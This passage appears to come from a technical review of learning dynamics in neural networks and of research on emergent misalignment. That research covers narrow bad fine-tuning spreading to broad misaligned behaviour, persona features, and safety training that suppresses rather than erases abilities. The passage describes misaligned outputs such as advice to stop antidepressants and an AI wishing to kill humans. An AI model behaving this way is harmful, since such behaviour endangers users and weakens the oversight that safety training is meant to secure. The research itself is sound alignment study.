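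Now suppose that Ben is honest but careless, and change his entry for secure code to −1. The table then has three modes, with strengths of about 3.10, 2.25 and 1.15. A network that has learned only the first mode predicts +0.27 for Ben's code, which has the wrong sign, because Ben resembles Ana in other ways. Adding the second mode changes the prediction to −0.51, and adding the third changes it to −1. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe the same error in a table of plants and animals, where the network attributes one plant's property to all plants until it can tell types of plant apart. They compare this to children who have just learned "nicest" and say "goodest".

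The example shows how a network could learn a broad factor before its exceptions, but it doesn't show where character ranks among the factors in real text. Language, topic and format probably explain much more of what comes next on a web page than the writer's morals do, so a linear network would learn them first. Directions for traits do form early in the pretraining of real models, which is consistent with this account. But it is a weak test, because in a run of trillions of tokens a model could learn many stronger modes first and still form these directions early.

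### What can change the order

Strongest-first learning depends on how training starts. Gradient descent keeps the difference $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ constant, and the derivation above set it to zero. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, found exact solutions for networks whose layers start with unequal weights, under the condition

$$W_2^{T} W_2 - W_1 W_1^{T} = c\,I.$$

When $c$ is near zero, the modes again follow S-curves. When $c$ is very large, positive or negative, every mode, whatever its strength, closes a fraction $1 - e^{-|c|t/\tau}$ of the gap to its target, so the modes are learned together instead of one after another. Researchers call the first regime "rich" and the second "lazy". A lazy network can fit the data just as well, but the layer with the large weights barely changes and learns none of the data's structure. A persona theory based on learned internal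 features therefore depends on training being at least partly rich.

The imbalance also matters when later training is meant to reverse what a network has learned. Suppose a mode has reached strength $s$ and fitting the new data requires $-s$. With equal weights, $a = w_1^2$ can never be negative, so the mode shrinks to zero and stalls there. With unequal weights, one weight can pass through zero while the other stays away from it, and the reversal succeeds. Dominé and colleagues proved this for the full network. In their fine-tuning experiments, networks also learned new data faster and better after the layers were rescaled to increase $c$. Fine-tuning on the same data can therefore have different effects on two networks that behaved identically beforehand.

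The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can reverse the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version of Muon, a newer alternative to ordinary gradient descent, and finds that all modes grow at the same rate until each reaches its target, so a mode of strength 1 finishes before a mode of strength 3. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that training on random batches of data preserves the stages but makes each mode take longer.

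Another complication arises when two modes have similar strengths. According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), the layers then need not line up with each mode separately, only with the plane the two span. If honesty and kindness were about equally strong factors in text, we shouldn't expect to find a clean direction for each. Depth may help. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that deeper linear networks end up with more abstract representations if the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

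### From saddle to saddle

Learning pauses between modes because the network passes near saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. One saddle point is at $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, where neither weight changes even though the error is large. A network with small initial weights starts near this point and leaves it slowly. Once it has learned the strong mode, it is near another saddle point, with the weak mode still near zero, and it slows down again.

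*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) showed that such saddles exist in many kinds of network, including those with attention. At each saddle, a wide network computes only what a narrower network could. Moving to the next saddle adds one or a few effective units. Each added unit gives a linear network another mode, a ReLU network another kink in its piecewise linear output, and an attention layer another head.

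In the linear case, the network learns modes at different times because their strengths in the data differ. If the weights start at a small size $\varepsilon$, then by the time the strongest mode, with strength $s_1$, has grown to ordinary size, the weights for a weaker mode of strength $s_2$ have only reached about $\varepsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. For strengths of 3 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 0.01. In a simplified form of attention without softmax, small random differences in the starting weights also affect the timing, and they decide which head learns first. Early growth there resembles $dv/dt = v^2$, so a head that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 when a head that started at 0.009 has only reached 0.08. Making all the data's modes equally strong removed the intermediate plateaus from Zhang and colleagues' linear networks but only shortened those of the attention model.

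The theory also predicts when stages should disappear. Large random starting weights put a network too far from the saddles, and Zhang and colleagues saw the plateaus shrink as they increased the starting scale. Tanh networks begin by learning a single direction but probably do not then move from saddle to saddle. For deep ReLU networks, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a similar bias for the first escape only. Along the best escape route, the largest singular value in layer $\ell$ exceeds the others by a factor of at least $\ell^{1/4}$, a lower bound of only 2 at layer 16.

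### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory predicts stages for a different reason. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, summarise its central formula, due to Sumio Watanabe. Leaving out smaller terms, the score of a region of parameter space is

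$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the average loss of the region's best solution and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The region with the lowest $F$ attracts most of the belief.

The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how precisely the parameters must be set. The volume of parameter settings that add at most a small extra loss $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, so a lower $\lambda$ means more settings are acceptable. In the one-mode network above, every pair of weights with $w_1 w_2 = s$ is a perfect solution. Moving along that curve does not change the loss and moving off it raises the loss, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If both parameters had to be exact, $\lambda$ would be 1. Neural networks have a lot of this freedom to change parameters without changing the loss, which is called degeneracy.

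Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a $\lambda$ that is higher by 5. After 1,000 examples, the complex solution has an advantage of 10 from its better fit and a penalty of about 35 for its extra complexity, so the learner favours the simple one. After 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is about 46, so the learner favours the complex one. The learner's belief jumps from one solution to the other at around 4,200 examples, although nothing in the data has changed. Like the linear theory, this account favours factors that explain many behaviours at once, since they reduce the loss a lot while adding little complexity. It also implies that a network can learn a strong pattern late if it needs an elaborate mechanism to represent it.

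Real training follows one path through parameter space rather than weighing all settings at once. Elliott and colleagues call the connection between these two processes conjectural for language models and other transformers, so researchers test it by estimating $\lambda$ at many points during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) did this for a small language model and for a transformer that learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. The language model first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer common phrases, and later formed attention heads that copy a continuation from earlier in the text. Changes in degeneracy coincided with changes in structure and behaviour, which the researchers consider preliminary evidence of a link. Elliott and colleagues have since found similar stages in an RL agent that moves around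 a small grid.

### Three phases in real language models

Larger models go through phases too, though the loss curve hides them. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined saved checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They fed in 15,000 passages of web text, recorded the internal representation of each passage's last token, and measured how many directions these representations used. If a share $p_i$ of the variance lies along direction $i$, the effective number of directions is

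$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Two equally used directions give 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.4.

The number first fell sharply while the learning rate ramped up. It then grew two- to threefold, and during this expansion the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Later it shrank again, as variance concentrated along the dominant directions. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during this compression. In the longest run, further rounds of expansion and compression followed.

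The linear theory can explain at most the expansion, because a linear network that learns one mode after another only adds directions. Li and colleagues therefore built a toy with linear features and a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities. The toy went through all three phases only when some tokens were more common than others and the features had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. If either condition was missing, the representation expanded and then levelled off. When both were met, the toy separated the common tokens first and then had to fit the rare ones into directions already in use. Language models meet both conditions, so a toy in which all tokens are equally frequent will not show the compression.

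The pattern continued during post-training of an 8-billion-parameter model, where SFT and DPO increased the number of directions and RL on checkable tasks reduced it. After 2,400 steps of RL, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than its starting checkpoint when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256. This is consistent with a narrowing of behaviour, though Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

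One check bears on the hope for a small theory of behaviour. Keeping only the ten strongest directions in the representation, meaning those with the most variance, cut a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on science questions from 84% to 23%. Removing the strongest directions instead made little difference. The strongest directions are therefore not necessarily the ones that carry a model's knowledge. The test did not cover character, which might still be simpler, but researchers cannot assume they will find it in the few strongest directions.

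### Training on the outputs of earlier models

Developers now train models partly on text that earlier models wrote. Resolution asks whether this loop would preserve personas or erase them. The closest solved case is iterated learning, in which each generation learns from the outputs of the one before. Linguists use it to explain how languages become regular.

Jarvis and colleagues analysed it in deep linear networks. Each generation starts from small weights and stops training before it has learned everything, and the strength each mode has reached becomes the next generation's target. If each generation stops at $2\tau$, then of the two modes from the start of this section, the mode of strength 1 reaches 0.36 in the first generation, 0.04 in the second and 0.011 in the third, which is almost back to its starting value, while the mode of strength 3 is still at 2.98. A weaker target also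 makes learning slower, which causes further decline. In a network with one weight matrix, both modes would keep 86% of their strength each generation and be down to 23% after ten.

The loop therefore amplifies differences in strength until only the stronger modes remain. In the family of datasets that Jarvis and colleagues studied, the strongest mode always included the compositional structure, which consists of reusable parts such as words for colour and shape. Names that applied to single objects belonged mostly to weaker modes and faded. Jarvis and colleagues proved that training over several generations can guarantee this separation where stopping a single generation's training early cannot. They also proved that the process works fastest at a depth of about $1 - 2\ln a_0$, or 15 layers for a starting value $a_0$ of 0.001.

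If the loop were applied to the invented speakers, it would keep the contrast between well-meaning and malicious speakers but lose the detail that Ben is careless. Later generations would learn from data in which honesty and secure code are more strongly correlated than in the original. Whether that would be good for alignment depends on which contrast is strongest, and the loop does not select for good character over bad.

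"Keep" is also an approximation, because the formula leaves every mode slightly short of its target and the shortfalls add up over generations. If training stops at $2\tau$, even the strong mode would collapse after about 60 generations, although training longer in each generation makes the shortfall exponentially smaller. The networks also relabel the complete dataset every time and never produce a new signal. Real models produce a finite sample of text, and quality often degrades when other models repeatedly train on it, which is known as model collapse. Jarvis and colleagues present their result as more hopeful than that, but say it needs to be extended to nonlinear networks.

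### What the linear theory leaves out

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes deep linear networks as useful because they keep many hallmarks of deep learning while remaining solvable. The features these networks lack still matter for questions about a model's character.

Softmax removes the fixed target. With squared error, a mode stops growing when it reaches $s$. If a softmax output chooses between two answers and one of them is always correct, the equation becomes

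$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2a}{1 + e^{a}},$$

and $a$ keeps growing, ever more slowly, without a final value. Softmax also ties the outputs together, since raising one token's probability lowers the others, so the modes no longer evolve independently.

Attention lets one part of a text change how the network processes another. A linear network applies the same matrix to every input, so it can only add the effect of the speaker to the effect of the situation. This is enough to represent that malicious speakers lie more and that people lie more when nobody is watching. But much of the behaviour that alignment researchers fear is conditional, such as lying only when nobody is watching, and a linear network cannot represent one speaker who does this alongside another who is honest in both situations.

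The derivation treats the correlations in $\Sigma_{yx}$ as fixed before training begins. In RL, however, the model's own behaviour generates the examples, so the correlations shift as reward changes that behaviour, and the strongest mode at the start of a run may not be the strongest halfway through.

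## Why does training on one narrow bad behaviour spread to others?

In a deep linear network, training on one behaviour also changes any other behaviour that belongs to the same mode. Askin and colleagues used their synthetic world to look for a similar effect in a transformer. They found that a narrowly trained behaviour spreads mostly to requests of the same kind, and the topic matters much less.

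### One prompt in the synthetic world

Here is an invented example that follows their rules. A domain owns 16 steps, joined by one-way arrows with fixed probabilities, and the random walk behind each prompt is three to six steps long. Suppose it visits steps 7, 12, 31, 12 and 20. The network sees only the tokens from each step's grammar, two to five at a time, so step 12 may appear as *b f* the first time and *b b f* the second. A label for the task comes first. If every letter stands for one token and the label is *q v*, the whole prompt might read:

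*q v k m t b f d x s p b b f g h*

Suppose *q v* means "first or last". The aligned answer is the last step of the walk, so the network should produce a fresh version of step 20, such as *g g h*, followed by the task's closing marker. The misaligned answer is a version of step 7. Both count as coherent, and anything else as incoherent. The network has to work out from the tokens alone where one step ends and the next begins, which strings stand for the same step, and what the label means.

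Askin and colleagues call each combination of a domain and a task a cell. In the smaller of their two worlds, which has five domains and six tasks, 60% of pretraining examples have the misaligned answer. Alignment training on all 30 cells then takes 3,000 gradient steps. The bad training on one cell is tiny by comparison, at ten gradient steps of 16 examples each. For domain $d$ and task $t$, the effect is

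$$\Delta v_2(d,t) = v_2^{\text{after}}(d,t) - v_2^{\text{before}}(d,t),$$

where $v_2$ is the percentage of outputs that match the misaligned answer.

### How far the misaligned answer spreads

In one run, the bad training used the first domain and a task called "unique or repeated". The task's aligned answer is the first step that occurs only once in the walk, and its misaligned answer is the first step that occurs more than once. The table applies all six tasks to the example walk, and its last column gives the measured increase in misaligned answers in percentage points.

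| Task | Aligned answer | Misaligned answer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (trained) | 7 | 12 | 84 to 93 |
| Most or least frequent | 12 | a step that occurs once | 59 to 78 |
| First or last | 20 | 7 | 28 to 39 |
| Second or next-to-last | 12, then 20 | 12, then 7 | 11 to 21 |
| Ends or middle | 7, then 20 | 31 | 11 to 21 |
| Majority or minority | 20 | 7 | about 0 |

The ranges cover all five domains, so the topic made almost no difference on the trained task. The misaligned answer took over even in a domain that shares almost no transitions with the training domain. Incoherent outputs stayed near zero, which means the network had swapped one valid answer for another and was not simply damaged.

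Askin and colleagues explain the differences between tasks by shared ways of selecting steps, such as by position or by count. The rules of their tasks only partly support this. In the example, "majority or minority" has the same two answers as "first or last", because no step fills more than half of the walk and the task then falls back on the last and first steps. Since a walk never has the same step twice in a row, a majority is possible only in walks of three or five steps, so the two tasks have the same two answers in at least half of all walks. Yet one moved by 28 to 39 points and the other not at all. In the larger world, training on "first or last" moved "majority or minority" by at most 5 points, while two other tasks moved by 34 and 41. The spread probably depends on how similar the computations inside the network are, which may not match how similar the rules look to a person.

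Something more abstract than a habit of naming a particular position must have spread, perhaps a switch between the answer from alignment training and the other one. If a walk has no repeats, the misaligned answer to the trained task is the last step, but the misaligned answer to "first or last" is the first step. A habit of naming the last step would therefore have made the network look more aligned on that second task. Askin and colleagues found a single direction in the network's activations that works a little like a switch. Adding it to the aligned network cut aligned answers across all cells from 96% to 23%, but subtracting it from the misaligned network only raised them from 55% to 64%.

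The larger world allows a cleaner comparison of task and domain, because some of its tasks differ by known amounts. Each of these tasks splits the pool of 64 steps into two halves. The aligned answer is the first step of the walk that comes from one half, and the misaligned answer is the first from the other. If the aligned halves $A$ and $B$ of two tasks share 28 of their 32 steps, their similarity is

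$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{28}{36} \approx 0.78.$$

Two other tasks had similarities of 0.60 and 0.33 to the trained one, where 0.33 is the average for two random halves. For domains, comparing the transition probabilities gave similarities of 0.40, 0.21 and 0.09. Both scales therefore run from identical to roughly unrelated. The effect shrank as similarity fell on either scale, but changing the task reduced it sharply even between similar domains, while much of it remained when the domain changed. When the trained task was "first or last", misaligned answers to that task rose by 21 to 37 points even in two domains that had not appeared at any stage of training.

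Bad behaviour spread further on tasks that the network had already learned well. Askin and colleagues measured learning by how often the aligned network gave the aligned answer to new prompts, and this rate correlated strongly with the spread to other domains. They suggest that the network handles a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so a change made in one domain reaches the others. The correlation weakened when they divided the spread by the effect in the training domain, which means that bad behaviour spread less on harder tasks partly because those tasks were harder to corrupt in the first place. The correlation also rests on only six tasks, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.8 would arise by chance more than one time in twenty.

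When the narrow training used a hard task, the misaligned answer spread further in networks that had seen more of it in pretraining. In the larger world, Askin and colleagues pretrained four networks in which the misaligned answer made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of examples. After alignment training, they trained each network on the misaligned answer in one cell and measured its average rate in the other 95. When that cell used the easiest task, the rate reached 15% to 18% whatever the pretraining share. When it used the hardest task, the rate rose from about 7% at the lowest share to about 15% at the highest. Relative to the effect in the trained cell, it rose from 20% to 37%. These are final rates, not increases over the aligned network, so some of the rise could come from misaligned answers that alignment training had failed to remove. They did not try a share of zero, so the experiment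 can't show whether the misaligned answer would still spread in a network pretrained without it.

### The same grid in English

For ordinary English, Askin and colleagues combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), making 12 cells with 4,100 training prompts each. Every prompt has a good and a bad response. In one medical advice prompt, a user who feels well on an antidepressant asks whether to stop taking it. The bad response encourages stopping, and the good one explains the danger and refers the user to the prescribing doctor. In a finance critique prompt, a user asks about a post that tells new investors to put all their money into clean energy, and the bad response praises the post.

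They fine-tuned three open models, of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the bad responses from one cell at a time and tested each resulting model on all 12. In all three, misalignment was again usually highest where the test task matched the training task, and it varied much less between domains. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because in both the model can tell the user directly what to do. The training task also affected the overall amount of misalignment. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the average over all test cells was 24% after training on summaries and 63% after training on tutoring. Across training domains, the average ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

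The pattern across tasks may arise partly because some prompts leave more room for a fluent, harmful answer. An open question about a risky investment leaves more room than a request to summarise a passage about mathematics, which leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room there was in each of 240 further prompts, covering 29 topics, before any fine-tuned model had answered them. Prompts with more room produced more misaligned answers. But every task in this set had the same mix of ratings, and the highest rates of misaligned answers still tended to come from the trained task, so differences in room cannot be the whole explanation.

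Good behaviour spread with less regard to task and domain than bad behaviour did. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on good responses from a single combination of task and domain, misalignment on the 240 prompts usually fell close to zero, even if neither the task nor the domain matched the original bad training. Wang and colleagues found much the same in GPT-4o, where about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Askin and colleagues suspect that alignment returns so easily because these models had extensive safety training before the experiment. They could test this in their synthetic network by varying the length of its alignment training, but they report realignment only for the English models.

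### Shared persona features

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes accounts based on personas, on the intent that the training data implies, and on the training process itself. Each account rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against one another. The synthetic world offers a partial test, because its text contains no characters or intentions and its whole history is known.

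The main evidence for personas comes from features inside the model. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after it learned to give bad advice, took the 1,000 whose activity had grown most, and added each one to the original model's activations. They found ten features that controlled misalignment, several of which they linked to misaligned characters. The same features also controlled misalignment in models trained on different subjects. Their RL result supports the persona explanation too. A grader's score carries far less information than a written example, so if scores alone can produce broad misalignment, the training is probably drawing on something the model already has.

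Nadaf tested this causally in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before any bad training, he ran the same responses through the model under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. He used the differences in the model's activations to define a small set of directions, which overlapped heavily across four unrelated domains, including code. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the prompt-derived directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But removing them during fine-tuning also kept the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the spread can be stopped without stopping that learning too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share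 a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five attention heads most associated with misalignment were in the same places in every fine-tuned model it examined.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that closeness to the training data explains the effect better than an evil persona does. Before fine-tuning models on the bad data, they ran that data and 822 user prompts through the models and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same content also caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when it appeared as code than as a request for advice. This fits the finding about tasks, because completing a function and giving advice are different tasks even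 when the content is the same.

They also question whether there is one shared direction. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the misalignment directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Nadaf's directions covered code, but he extracted them from contrasting speakers rather than fine-tuned models, so the two results may concern different kinds of direction.

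Their most direct argument against personas is weaker. They told ordinary models to act evil and found that harmfulness no longer depended on distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.08. But that average combines very different results. OLMo's correlation was almost the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65), while Gemma's was strongly positive with the evil prompt. A persona also need not appear equally in every context. In the persona hierarchy model, for example, behaviour learned in one context spreads less to distant ones.

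The synthetic world supports a limited version of their conclusion. The answer to each pretraining example is chosen separately, so no stretch of text comes from a speaker who prefers misaligned answers in general. The behaviour still spreads between tasks, and one direction still steers it. Finding such a direction in a language model is therefore weak evidence for a persona by itself. The case for personas depends on what else the direction does, such as activating on text about villains. The result also doesn't rule out that personas add to the spread in real models. Adding speakers with consistent preferences to the synthetic pretraining data would show how much they add.

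The behaviours that spread are also not always the same. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They tested each model only on prompts outside its training subject and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning. Models with nearly identical overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. A single toxic persona would not easily produce this variety, but several personas might.

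### Overtraining

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the spread to training that continues after a model has learned its task. They saved checkpoints during runs of about 40 steps on insecure code and looked for the last one at which the model was no less aligned than a copy trained on secure code. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the model had by then learned 93% of the task on average. In five of the seven, stopping at that checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offers no such checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

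Reckless medical advice is an exception. Training on it made all 12 models in that comparison misaligned, on average when they were only 39% of the way through learning the task, and early stopping never prevented this while keeping 90% of the task learning. Schreiber and Goldstein again attribute this to similarity, because the medical data lies closer to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety. The exception also limits their advice to stop early, which works only when the bad behaviour and its side effects are far enough apart.

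In the synthetic world, the behaviour spread after 160 examples, so spreading doesn't require long overtraining there. But Askin and colleagues report results only from the end of the bad training, and the trained cell may have changed before the others did. Such a delay wouldn't rule out persona selection, which also starts slowly under gradient descent when the favoured character is rare.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a more gradual pattern. In most of their runs, as the training loss fell, misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the loss. They then tried a range of learning-rate schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice to find one that fitted the data equally well without the misalignment, but none did. When they used at least 200 test questions, no run scored more than about four points out of 100 higher in alignment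 than a run that fitted the data less well. The two studies are compatible, since the loss can keep falling long after a model has begun to write insecure code reliably. But if misalignment follows the loss, a model stopped early will fit the data less well, even when a test of the task doesn't detect the difference.

### Forgetting of earlier safety training

Another possibility is that the bad training undoes alignment training, returning the model to its pretrained behaviour, rather than teaching it a new character. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model: pretrained, aligned, and aligned then fine-tuned on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code versions gave similar, fairly high probabilities to an answer in which an AI wishes to kill dangerous humans. The aligned version gave that answer a much lower probability.

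Giordani also compared the gradients from insecure code with those from the same code labelled as educational and, after subtracting the average gradient, found that they were often unrelated or opposed. The subtraction removes whatever the two have in common and tends to make the remainders point in opposite directions, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that the insecure version pushes against alignment. Nadaf kept the common part and found that it was much larger than the remainder.

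Several results suggest that forgetting isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it had no safety training to forget. Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice still made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But it had learned to be helpful, which is also good behaviour that a model can lose. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), which they see as a sign of erosion. They acknowledge that these models may instead be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

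Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the pretrained and misaligned models. If the misaligned model is returning to the pretrained model's behaviour, both should give their worst answers to the same questions. The correlation between their scores across questions was about 0.3, so one model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the other's. Their average scores usually differed as well. However, the pretrained model hasn't been trained to answer questions, so its scores are a rough guide. Zhang and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison with a model that has learned to follow instructions but has had no safety training.

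In the synthetic world, the pretraining mixture is known exactly. A network in the smaller world that simply returned to it would give the misaligned answer about 60% of the time in every task. Instead, the rate reached 84% to 93% for the trained task in all five domains and hardly changed for "majority or minority". For the easiest task, the behaviour spread about as far in a network that had seen only misaligned answers in pretraining as in one that had seen them in a third of examples, although the first had much more misaligned behaviour to return to. For the hardest task, it spread further in the first network, so forgetting may matter more where alignment training had less to build on. A pretraining share of zero, which was not tested, would separate the two explanations, because the network would have no earlier misaligned behaviour to return to and any spread would have to come from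 the later training.

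## Does fine-tuning remove a behaviour or only stop it from showing?

Misaligned models returned to good behaviour after training on a few hundred good examples, perhaps because the effects of their earlier safety training had survived. Bad behaviour might survive safety training in the same way. Experiments on small models suggest that fine-tuning first suppresses a behaviour and only later, if at all, erases what produced it.

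### Counting letters

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk and colleagues pretrained transformers with about three million parameters on five simple tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned each model to count only the letter *b* and checked what happened to its ability to count *a*.

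In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get every answer right by counting the *a*s, as before, and adding one. If $f(x)$ is the old ability, a model that does this computes $g(f(x))$, where $g(n) = n + 1$. The team calls $g$ a wrapper. The model appears to have lost the ability to count *a*s, but it still counts them internally.

To find the wrapper, the team deleted neurons. In models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining and were fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count *a*, while performance on *b* fell. The team chose these neurons by their effect on the old task, but deleting so few is unlikely to have created a counting mechanism. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, could usually still recover the number of *a*s. When pretraining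 had taught several prompt labels for the counting task and fine-tuning used only one, the model also still counted *a* perfectly under the other labels, provided that *b* had been common enough in pretraining.

Finally, the team retrained the models on the old task. Models that had often counted *b* in pretraining could count *a* again after 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely counted *b* could do so after about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* but not *a* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the first group had a large head start and the second a modest one. Fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers about *a* did not remove the ability either, and retraining restored it about as fast.

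The learning rate mattered, though. The team also tested models in which a tool called Tracr had written the counting program directly into the weights. After these models were fine-tuned at the highest learning rate, retraining in small steps no longer restored the program.

### Stories without twists

The team's plot-twist experiment has a better control, a model pretrained without twists. The team fine-tuned the other models on stories without twists ("filtering"), and in some runs also attached the instruction "Twist" to stories that had none ("misleading labels"). It then retrained all the models on stories with twists. The table gives the share of generated stories that contained a twist, for fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates.

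| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and misleading labels | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone left many twists in place, so its quick recovery is weak evidence. The model with misleading labels is a fairer comparison because it started at the same level as the control, and it recovered faster. But nearly all the shares are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on about 16 stories. If so, the gap after 30 steps is four stories. The loss on twist stories is a steadier measure and supports the same conclusion. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

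### How safety training sets unsafe requests apart

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built a similar small version of the whole training pipeline to study refusals. Each prompt combines task tokens, which stand for an operation, with text tokens, which stand for what the operation applies to. In English, "design" would be a task and "bicycle" or "bomb" the text. Whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination, since designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both fine. In the synthetic data, a grammar generates the text, and each task token stands for a fixed rule that replaces every symbol with another. The experimenters decide which combinations count as unsafe. The model first learns the grammar and the operations, then learns to follow instructions, and finally learns to output a "null" token, its version of a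 refusal, when a combination is unsafe.

The team compared one layer's weights before safety training, $W$, with the weights afterwards, $W + \Delta W$. Singular value decomposition splits the change into separate directions, so for an incoming activation $a$ the layer now computes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{T} a)\,u_i.$$

The vectors $v_i$ determine which inputs trigger the change, and the vectors $u_i$ determine what the change adds to the layer's output. $v_i^{T} a$ was larger for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, where it was close to zero and the layer worked almost as before. The $u_i$ lay mostly outside the set of outputs that $W$ could produce, so unsafe prompts received a component that safe prompts lacked. In the deeper layers the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters, and 62% of the variance among unsafe prompts lay along a single direction, compared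 with 12% among safe ones.

Jain and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which trains the model to imitate the refusal while raising the loss on the unwanted answer. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more widely than supervised fine-tuning and made the output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe prompts. Much of the difference seems to be a matter of degree. When the team scaled up the weight change from supervised fine-tuning, using $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$ with $\alpha$ above 1, the model refused more reliably and still handled safe prompts well.

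Even the method called unlearning left the ability in place, since the model still carries out the task when an unsafe prompt gets past the safety training. The activations for such a prompt resemble those for a safe one, and the weight change from training, $\Delta W$, has little effect on them.

To check this on real models, the team compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. The chat versions also separated the two kinds of instruction, and their weight changes again pointed mostly outside the range of the original weights. But the differences between the versions reflect all of post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training. The ranking of the three methods comes from the synthetic world.

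### Fast suppression, slow erasure

Both studies mostly examined models at the end of a fine-tuning run. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept training for up to ten million steps to find out whether the hidden ability lasts. Their data come from a four-level grammar in which a top symbol expands into a pair of symbols, and each of those into another pair, down to 16 tokens. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, or synonyms. After pretraining, the team deleted half of the synonyms at every level and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the rest.

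The model soon stopped producing deleted expansions. The time this took at level $\ell$, counted from the bottom, followed

$$t_\ell \propto m_{\text{keep}}^{\,\ell/2},$$

where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of synonyms kept for each symbol. With three kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues explain this by the weaker correlation between higher-level symbols and individual tokens, which gives training a weaker signal, though their derivation strictly covers only the bottom level.

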